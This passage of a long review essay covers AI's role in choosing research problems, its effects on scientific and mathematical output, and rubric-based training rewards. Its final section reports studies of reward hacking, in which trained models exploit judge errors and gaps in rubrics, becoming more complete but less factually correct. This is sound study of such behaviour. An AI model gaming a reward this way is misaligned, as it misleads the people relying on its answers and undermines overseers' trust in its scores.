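The results for reviewers' scores are the most interesting, because the model had never trained on those scores. It must have learned something about how researchers receive papers beyond how often they cite them. It also kept most of its advantage when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so it wasn't just recognising famous names or universities.

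But predicting how people will receive a paper doesn't require judging whether the work is good. In one example, the trained model correctly picked a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data. Its reasoning referred to the publication dates, the "citation momentum" and how quickly methods in each area go out of date. A publisher could reason the same way without caring about either paper. Early citations are also an especially poor guide in mathematics, where most citations arrive late. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

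They then used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. That model read a recent paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, so an idea that won two of its three comparisons received a reward of ⅔.

Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that had never been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to write ideas that language models rate highly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers give too little weight to novelty compared with experts. Nobody carried out any of the proposed ideas.

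The first model learned to predict a community's reactions, which could help an editor find overlooked papers. But if researchers chose their topics by its predictions, the topics it recommended would attract more citations, and those citations would no longer be independent evidence that its recommendations were good.

### Rediscovering a textbook

Mathematicians also have to choose concepts. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a program that starts with a few definitions and forms new ones by applying fixed rules. Suppose it has the relation x × z = y. One rule turns this into the condition that some z satisfies the relation, which means that x divides y. Another rule counts the numbers x that meet this condition, which gives the number of divisors of y. A third rule fixes a value, and setting the number of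 divisors to two gives the primes.

The same rule could just as easily have produced the numbers with exactly seven divisors, which are 64, 729 and the other sixth powers of primes. Since nothing in the rules favours the primes, the program needs a measure of interestingness, a formula that scores each new concept and so determines which ones it develops.

Programmers used to write these measures by hand. AM, a system from 1977, relied on 243 rules of thumb. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write measures as short programs, kept the ones that worked best and asked for variations on them. A measure worked well if it led the system to concepts and statements in a standard collection. The collection for number theory had 180 items, drawn from an introductory book, and the one for a small finite field had 67. The table gives the average number found in 60 seconds.

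| Starting point | Random choices | Best handwritten measure | Best learned measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, "the next number" and equality | 4.7 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Basic arithmetic | 4.4 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| A finite field with 27 elements | 2.3 | 5.4 | 11.3 |

The best handwritten measure gave higher scores to concepts that took fewer steps to build. The learned measures did much better when the system started with arithmetic, but they still gave some odd scores. For example, one scored equality so highly that the system produced many redundant or empty statements about it.

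Inclusion in a textbook is probably a better sign of value than early citations, since generations of mathematicians have kept those concepts and dropped others. But the experiment rewards agreement with choices people have already made, so a brilliant new concept would have scored zero because it wasn't in the book. The language model that wrote the measures had presumably also been trained on text about primes and divisors, so the measures may reflect prior knowledge of the target concepts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) also aims to help discovery systems select results that interest human mathematicians.

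### What people and models find interesting

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online and 12 language models to rate contest problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings of interest, depending on the model. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's.

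The best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but the task was fairly easy. It had only 18 problems, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?"

Despite this agreement, people distinguished interest from difficulty, while the reasoning models' ratings of the two were almost interchangeable. A model that selects whatever is hard would be a poor guide to research, because many hard problems aren't worth the effort.

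The models also failed to reproduce the disagreement among people. If half the people rate a problem at 20 and half at 80, a model that always answers 50 gets the average right but matches nobody's rating. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the spread of people's ratings. The distance was 21.2 points for GPT-5, compared with 9.5 between two groups of people. Combining four different models reduced it to 9.1. Research communities benefit when people disagree about what is interesting, because they then work on different things.

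Models' ratings mostly stopped agreeing with people's when models wrote the problems. People found many of these problems engaging, but even the best model's ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.34, which could have been chance. An AI system that invents its own questions would have to judge problems like these. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The participants were people recruited online and, in a second survey, competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups judged contest problems, so the study provides little evidence about research mathematicians.

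### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In one study, experts rated research ideas about language models and gave higher scores to those from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to those from people. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from people or the AI agent.

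| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure that the two studies shared. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, the final difference could have been due to chance.

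Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so these scores don't show how well AI chooses ideas now. The findings about expert ratings are less dated. Experts' ratings of an idea were mostly a weak guide to how it would turn out, and among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting tended to become less exciting papers. This weakens the evidence from Tong and colleagues, whose second model was tested only on how language models rated its ideas, not on how the ideas turned out. It also means that training a model on such ratings would teach it to write attractive proposals.

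### Choosing a direction within a problem

Taste matters in solving a problem as well as in choosing one, because most lines of attack fail. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (12 August 2026), Gowers suggests that language models succeed by knowing a lot and trying many approaches until one works. Mathematicians can't work this way, so they develop a "nose" for when they are making progress and abandon approaches that aren't getting anywhere.

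Suppose a proof takes 12 steps, with ten plausible options at each. An exhaustive search would have to check a trillion routes. Someone who can tell which two options are promising at each step has only 4,096 to check. A computer that works a thousand times faster can take an exhaustive search only three steps deeper in the same time, so for long arguments, good judgment about which options to try helps far more than speed.

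Gowers had the impression that ChatGPT was not yet as good as a mathematician at sensing which approaches were promising. It often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress. He suspects that this is partly because the published proofs in the training data leave out failed attempts. Models may also have little need to search selectively because they work fast. He suggests penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends.

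*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay from the same month, makes a similar distinction. It describes AI as very strong at searching and recombining ideas but weak at building a deep new theory. It also counts choosing the right direction as a form of creativity that AI has already shown.

Both pieces are already a little dated because they appeared before the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's October release. Gowers expected rapid progress and said a sign that models had caught up would be a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three in a line. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered, and afterwards it seemed to open up a new area to explore.

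### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in which AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

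The agents had no trouble with the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They went wrong when deciding what to do with those hypotheses, where they in effect lacked the nose that Gowers describes. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

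This is good evidence of a gap in the summer of 2026, but it covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. A second model failed in similar ways, though stronger models have appeared since. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment over time to show that the gap is growing, and the team plans to do this.

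METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has evidence on both sides. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America, that length doubled every four months in the original version, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are compatible because performance can improve quickly and still be poor.

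The strongest evidence that the gap is closing comes from AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If AI systems were hopeless at open-ended work, one might expect them to help less.

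METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A laboratory could also double its speed if people chose the directions and AI ran the experiments. Narayanan notes that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart, apparently full autonomy on a task, was still 0%.

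Better AI reviewers could also close the gap. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if a model can reliably recognise good research, developers can use its verdicts as a training reward. The AI reviewers in their experiment rejected bad papers but were given no good ones, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

### A test of problem choice

An inexpensive first test would check whether a model has learned taste or only how to predict popularity. Researchers could collect pairs of old papers in which one was popular at first but soon forgotten, and the other was ignored for years before becoming important. They would then have a model trained only on earlier literature pick the paper more worth pursuing. A model that had learned to predict early citations would pick the popular paper, while one that had learned taste should pick the neglected paper more often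 than experts did at the time. The main difficulty would be keeping later knowledge out of the training data.

A more decisive test would follow problems from the time they were proposed. Mathematicians and AI systems would each propose problems in several fields, and an editor would rewrite them all in the same style. A lottery would assign the problems to teams with equal access to AI tools, so that the test compared the choice of problems rather than the ability to solve them. After two years, and again after ten, experts who didn't know who had proposed each problem would judge what it had led to. They would look for new methods that other people used, better questions, and concepts that had entered teaching, and would ignore citation counts.

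Such a trial would have to be large. In the study by Si and colleagues, the final gap between human and AI ideas was 0.56 points overall. If the scores of individual ideas have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the trial would need about 50 ideas on each side to detect a gap of that size four times out of five. At 103 hours per idea, that is roughly 10,000 hours of work, and mathematical problems would probably need much longer. This would be expensive for one university, but it would cost far less than AI companies spend on solving problems.

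If the problems chosen by AI systems turned out as well as those chosen by mathematicians, the Leiden group could still argue that people should direct mathematical research. But its argument would have to be that people value directing the research, not that they are better at it than AI systems.

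## What happens to a field when measurable output becomes cheap?

A scientist who can write papers in half the time is usually better off. But if everybody in the field can do it, somebody has to read the extra papers, decide which deserve attention, and find problems that students can still publish on. Mathematicians have only a few months' experience of this. Scientists in other fields have used AI for longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects across millions of papers.

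The best-known warning predates most of this evidence. In a 2024 Nature article, anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist Molly Crockett wrote that AI could bring about a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They feared monocultures, in which the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out others, and illusions of understanding, in which scientists believe they understand more than they do.

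### More papers from a narrower range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in Nature) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" here mainly means older kinds of machine learning, such as networks that classify images.

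Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for the others.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, as if many people were working on one popular topic without much contact. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's funding priority made almost no difference.

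The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and doesn't show that science as a whole covers less ground than before. The total range would shrink only if scientists gave up other topics to write AI papers. Papers that use the same methods also share vocabulary, which may make their subjects seem closer than they are. And the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a given non-AI paper.

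The advantages for individuals may also be smaller than they look. Suppose half of all scientists write one paper in some period and half write ten, and each paper has a 1% chance of using AI. Scientists with at least one AI paper would then average about nine papers and the rest about five, even though AI had made nobody more productive. Hao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and they still found an advantage, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

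*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) analyzes 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the range of ideas narrowed, and null claims, which state that something has no effect, became much rarer. One possible reason for the drop in null claims is that language models never proposed a null hypothesis of this kind unprompted, while people did so more freely. When null claims are scarce, other laboratories may repeat experiments that have already failed.

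A comparison of papers before and after ChatGPT can't separate ChatGPT's effects from other changes at the time, such as the end of the rush of pandemic research. James Evans also worked on the study with Hao, so the two results don't come from independent teams. Messeri and Crockett therefore have some support on monocultures, but the measured narrowing is modest and its cause is uncertain.

### Polished writing stops being a sign of quality

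An editor with 50 submissions to sort can't check every result, so editors have treated precise, professional writing as a rough sign of careful research.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still does. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and noted how its word choices differed from the originals. They used these differences to estimate when each author began writing with a model, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who hadn't started.

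Output rose by 36% in the physics, mathematics and computer science archive, 53% in the biology archive, and 60% in the social science archive. Scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with increases of 43% to 89% depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Much of this is probably a real benefit, because a biologist who used to spend weeks on English prose can use that time for research.

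Kusumegi and colleagues then scored how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers apparently written without a model, but a lower chance among papers written with a model's help. The same reversal appeared in the scores reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

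This is the clearest evidence that AI itself has made a measure unreliable. General pressure to publish can't easily explain it, because both groups of papers come from the same months and were written under the same pressure. Weaker researchers may rely more on models, which would explain some of the reversal, but an editor who trusts good prose would be misled either way. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a causal failure, because the model improves the writing without improving the research.

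Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and university. If so, the researchers who gained most from help with English could lose some of what they gained.

The productivity figures are less reliable. The method misses authors who heavily edit a model's text. It also treats an author as an AI user from their first paper that shows signs of a model, so a busy period that would have happened anyway can look like an effect of AI. All the data involve models that are now long out of date.

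AI needn't send everyone to the same famous papers, which counts against the fear of monocultures. After Microsoft added an AI chat feature to Bing in February 2023, people who arrived from Bing opened books 26% more often compared with people who arrived from Google, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who adopted language models changed their references in the same direction. This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because scientists can read more widely and still crowd into the same topics.

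### One health survey, hundreds of similar papers

The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the results, and free software makes it easy to search them. The latest round has more than 700 variables, from vitamin levels to hours of sleep.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that report an association between one of these variables and one health condition. They found 341 published between 2014 and 9 October 2024. About four appeared each year through 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 by the October cutoff.

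Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a statistically significant result from a different study. At the usual significance threshold, a p-value of 0.05, a variable unconnected with depression has a 5% chance of passing. Somebody who tested 700 such variables would expect about 35 to pass. Researchers who test many variables at once therefore require stronger evidence for each. But if they publish one variable per paper, readers of any single paper can't see that stronger evidence is needed.

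When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction, treating the 28 papers as one study, only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant. The p-value for the link between depression and a Mediterranean diet, for example, rose from 0.039 to 0.161. Even this correction may be too lenient, since it counts only published associations. There were also signs that authors chose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data.

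Each paper can use real data and correct arithmetic, and even a reader who checks the calculations could come away with a false belief about depression.

Suchak and colleagues connect the surge with AI, but they didn't establish whether any particular paper had used it. The timing also points to an earlier cause. Papers of this kind had already jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that November. Free software for searching the survey existed before then, as did paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or low-quality papers. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how such groups could correlate every variable in a public database with every other, without starting from a hypothesis.

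*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* helps separate the two causes by counting papers that cover the same pairing of variable and condition as another paper.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers using NHANES | 2,535 | 5,182 | 2 times |
| One-variable papers found by Suchak and colleagues | 33 | 190 (to 9 October) | 6 times |
| Papers repeating the same pairing | 12 | 198 | 17 times |

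Interest in the survey doubled, while repetition grew about eight times as fast. This fits the idea that language models removed the last slow step, writing the paper. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the most likely explanation is that institutions already rewarded people for the number of papers they published, and AI made papers much easier to produce.

These papers also burden people who did not write them. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, note that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed the processes at some journals.

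### Counting crystals

In the search for new materials, the output was predictions rather than papers. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that the company considered the most stable. It described this as an order-of-magnitude increase in the number of known stable materials.

A crystal is stable in this sense if it has less energy than any mixture of other compounds its atoms could form instead. Computers can estimate this energy, so GNoME could propose a structure, check it, and learn from the result, much as a theorem-proving model learns from a proof checker. But someone who wants a better battery needs a crystal that is also new, useful, and possible for a chemist to make.

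In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many of the predicted compounds looked like minor variations on known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

A second dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that chose its targets using data from Google DeepMind and a public database. Its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalyzed the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the cases it had probably made a known substance in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions assumed that each element had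 its own position, so a known substance could look like a new one.

Google DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (736, according to the paper). That independence makes them good evidence that GNoME's predictions of stability can be right. They are weaker evidence of its usefulness, because people found them without its help and they amount to about one in 500 of the most stable predictions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

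*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay by Kohli, one of Google DeepMind's research leaders, still credits GNoME with "charting new universes of stable materials". Read literally, this is compatible with much of what Cheetham and Seshadri found, because the company counts stable structures while they ask how many of those are worth making. When each new crystal took a chemist months of work, the two numbers stayed fairly close, because few people would spend that long on a crystal that didn't seem worth making.

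A long list of candidates can still be valuable to a chemist who can filter it well. But the most striking evidence that AI speeds up materials research, a much-discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, turned out to be unusable. MIT reviewed the paper and declared that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

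### The queue moves to the laboratory

Surveying scientists gives more reliable evidence of gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a sample of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. They also reported more ideas from outside their own fields.

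About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) adds that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 for reading, coding and writing and 60 for experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, and even an instantaneous AI couldn't bring it below 60. The same AI can also suggest ideas for dozens of other projects, which then have to wait for laboratory time. In mathematics, Lean has largely removed the wait for proofs to be checked, so the delay now comes from people having to understand them.

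A longer backlog can help a laboratory that has some way to tell which hypotheses are promising, because it can choose a better one to test from 50 than from five. Otherwise, it may just pick the safest. Codreanu and colleagues report a tilt towards safer questions, which slightly strengthens the case for Messeri and Crockett's view.

The survey is limited because the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and estimated their own savings. Most of the researchers who ran it also work for Google, which sells the technology, but a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to stress the backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

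Other companies' studies also suggest that AI helps most where work was already going fairly well. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used the model most for tasks it already did well, not for the problems they called hardest. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

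Liao and colleagues also report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a measure of hope. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), only 250 people answered, and they were asked about an imaginary discovery that would have taken ten years without AI.

Still, some gains go beyond convenience. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that found a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age and one of the main causes of blindness. Robin did in hours the kind of reading and analysis that takes a team weeks or months. Patients will benefit only if the treatment passes trials, which AI has not made much shorter.

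Messeri and Crockett were right that science would produce more, but the evidence for illusions of understanding is thinner, and nobody has yet shown that scientists understand less. Scientists don't seem to accept AI's answers blindly. Codreanu told Hall that, of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. But checking that an answer is correct is different from understanding it, and none of these surveys compares what scientists think they understand with what they can explain.

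### Students who may leave

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, a Berkeley student told Ranade about losing all desire to put in effort. Such discouragement is common among early-career mathematicians. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, about 85% of them graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those asked, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

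*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) also reports that only 9% of respondents had become more likely to stay. AI developments had made 77% less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated, and 76% thought AI would make it harder for them to get a tenure-track job.

Brandenberger and colleagues, who are early-career researchers at MIT, call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through e-mail lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying doesn't measure how much someone's chance of staying changed, so a fall from 95% to 90% produced the same answer as a fall from 80% to 10%. People who felt discouraged in September may not have left by June. On the other hand, nearly everybody answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers, which probably encouraged few of them.

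Departments could soon check whether students act on these intentions by comparing how many finish and apply for academic posts with the figures from earlier years. They would need to allow for the job market, which one respondent called "frankly depressing" even without AI.

The students' comments show how AI can harm training by solving problems that students would otherwise learn from. One respondent wrote a first paper because an older student needed somebody to do simple but tedious calculations, which AI could probably do now. The respondent learned a great deal from the project and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD, and so urges supervisors to give students such problems even if ChatGPT could solve them.

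AI can produce the result of a student research project with little effort, but this doesn't train the student. A supervisor who wants only the result has less reason to involve a student, and a student who does the project anyway may be unable to publish the paper.

There are signs of something similar in the natural sciences. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The difference for established scientists was much smaller, 3.58 compared with 4.01. Juniors who used AI were promoted faster, so AI may offer fewer places with better prospects. But these are different kinds of projects, and a team that analyses existing data might always have needed fewer assistants than one that collects samples in the field.

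Researchers may also become less open about their work. Cohn described a list of open problems as an invitation, but one respondent to the mathematics survey now thinks that authors can't safely include open problems in their papers because somebody will give them to a model. Another used to love talking about work in progress but is now afraid to. A third says it is no longer possible to publish a partial result because someone may quickly use AI to complete it. Each of them is acting sensibly, but if everybody does the same, students will find it harder to learn what there is to work on.

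### Who gains in mathematics

Some respondents have benefited a great deal. They understand papers faster because they don't have to wait for a supervisor to answer questions, and they find old lemmas in textbooks thousands of pages long. One spends less time on details and more on how the pieces fit together. Another doesn't mind if AI takes over the discoveries: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

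Even the benefits can have drawbacks. One student gets stuck less often because AI always has more suggestions, but has missed some obvious observations that weren't among them: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". If many researchers experience this with the same few models, it could help explain why the range of ideas narrows. Another student sometimes asks AI to explain an argument step by step, and after each time finds it harder to work through one alone. This isn't really an illusion of understanding, since the student noticed the loss, but someone with that illusion wouldn't have reported it.

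Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool", with the qualification "at this stage in my career", and has used it to prove and formalise new theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes. An established mathematician brings judgement built up over years of working without AI. Etingof (2026), of MIT, advises beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. This would preserve most of the benefit, but it is slower than accepting the answer, and some students feel they don't have time. One student avoids AI to learn properly, and sees others who use it publish more papers.

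That student's difficulty comes partly from AI and partly from the habit of judging people by their publication lists. Several respondents make this distinction. One thinks AI "has exposed some bad habits of the math community". Another is relieved, and expects new results to count for less and "publish or perish" to die out. But if committees keep counting papers, AI will make the habit more harmful, because committees will increasingly be comparing candidates' willingness to publish work they haven't had time to understand.

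Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to what mathematics does for everyone else, such as preserving standards of proof. AI could reduce the number of jobs while making that function more important, or leave the jobs in place while the function decays. The survey mostly measures the first threat, but one student who responded thinks it would lead to the second. Even if AI can answer any mathematical question, the student expects people's collective understanding to decline because there will be less money for anyone to study the subject.

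## Can training reward understanding?

AI companies train models on correctness largely because a program can check it. If training could reward good explanations as reliably, AI might help people keep up with the results it produces. Researchers have already trained models on citations to teach them which problems to choose. Attempts to reward explanation face the same difficulty, because they also need a measurable substitute, in this case for readers' understanding.

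### One bit per proof

*Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, including Gowers and Juhász, 2024) complains that most mathematical datasets for machine learning mark each answer only as correct or incorrect. Such a mark carries one bit of information, so developers learn that a model failed but not how. The paper calls for datasets that label different kinds of error and include what George Pólya in 1949 called motivated proofs, in which the author explains where each step comes from.

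A single right-or-wrong bit also hides differences between correct answers. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared models' solutions to 382 competition problems. They had a model shorten each solution as far as possible without changing the argument, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 3.5 times as many words as necessary. They also rated how well solutions avoided heavy calculation, how easy they were to follow, and how much each model varied its methods. The most accurate models did well on several of these measures, but across all the models, accuracy correlated only weakly with each measure (rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.4).

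The study also shows why clarity can't replace correctness as a reward. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be very brief, accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points because the models skipped important steps. When the researchers included incorrect solutions in the comparison, most of the weaker models' ratings rose, because a wrong argument can be simple.

### Rewarding a checklist

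The most popular way to add more than one bit is a rubric, a written list of requirements like the marking scheme for an exam. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on questions in medicine and science as follows:

1. A language model reads a question and a trusted answer, and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 requirements, each with a weight.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
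3. Another model, the judge, decides which requirements each answer meets.
4. The reward is the weight of the requirements met, divided by the total weight.
5. Training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

If cⱼ is 1 when an answer meets requirement j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the requirement's weight, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The usual reward for correctness is the special case with one requirement.

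The best results came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of 10. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, it beat training with a judge that had no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. It gained 7% on a multiple-choice science test. But much of the improvement came from the trusted answer. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, the model scored 23.9% after training with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a trusted answer, 31.7% when the judge saw a trusted answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric based on one. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which gives an advantage to models trained with rubrics.

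Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used the method to teach a model to plan research. A language model extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of thousands of published papers. The model in training received only the goal, and a frozen copy of its original version graded its plans using both the goal and the requirements. Longer plans tended to meet more requirements, so Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words.

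Machine-learning experts then compared plans the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average mark of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. However, the trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear a plan was to carry out, and 36.4% on feasibility. After about 120 training steps, the grader's marks kept rising but marks from a stronger model no longer kept pace, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

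Nobody carried out the plans, and Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of an untested idea can be a poor guide to how it turns out. The rubrics may also reward imitation. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and its rubric required a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn to use tools. A good plan that took another approach would have lost a mark.

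In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two ways a model can exploit a rubric. One is to take advantage of the judge's mistakes. They trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and examined the requirements for which the model had just started to earn credit. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. The judge's most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

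The model can also exploit what the rubric leaves out, even with a better judge. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, since these are much easier to list than every way it could mislead. The exact figures are uncertain because doctors might have judged the answers differently, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting.

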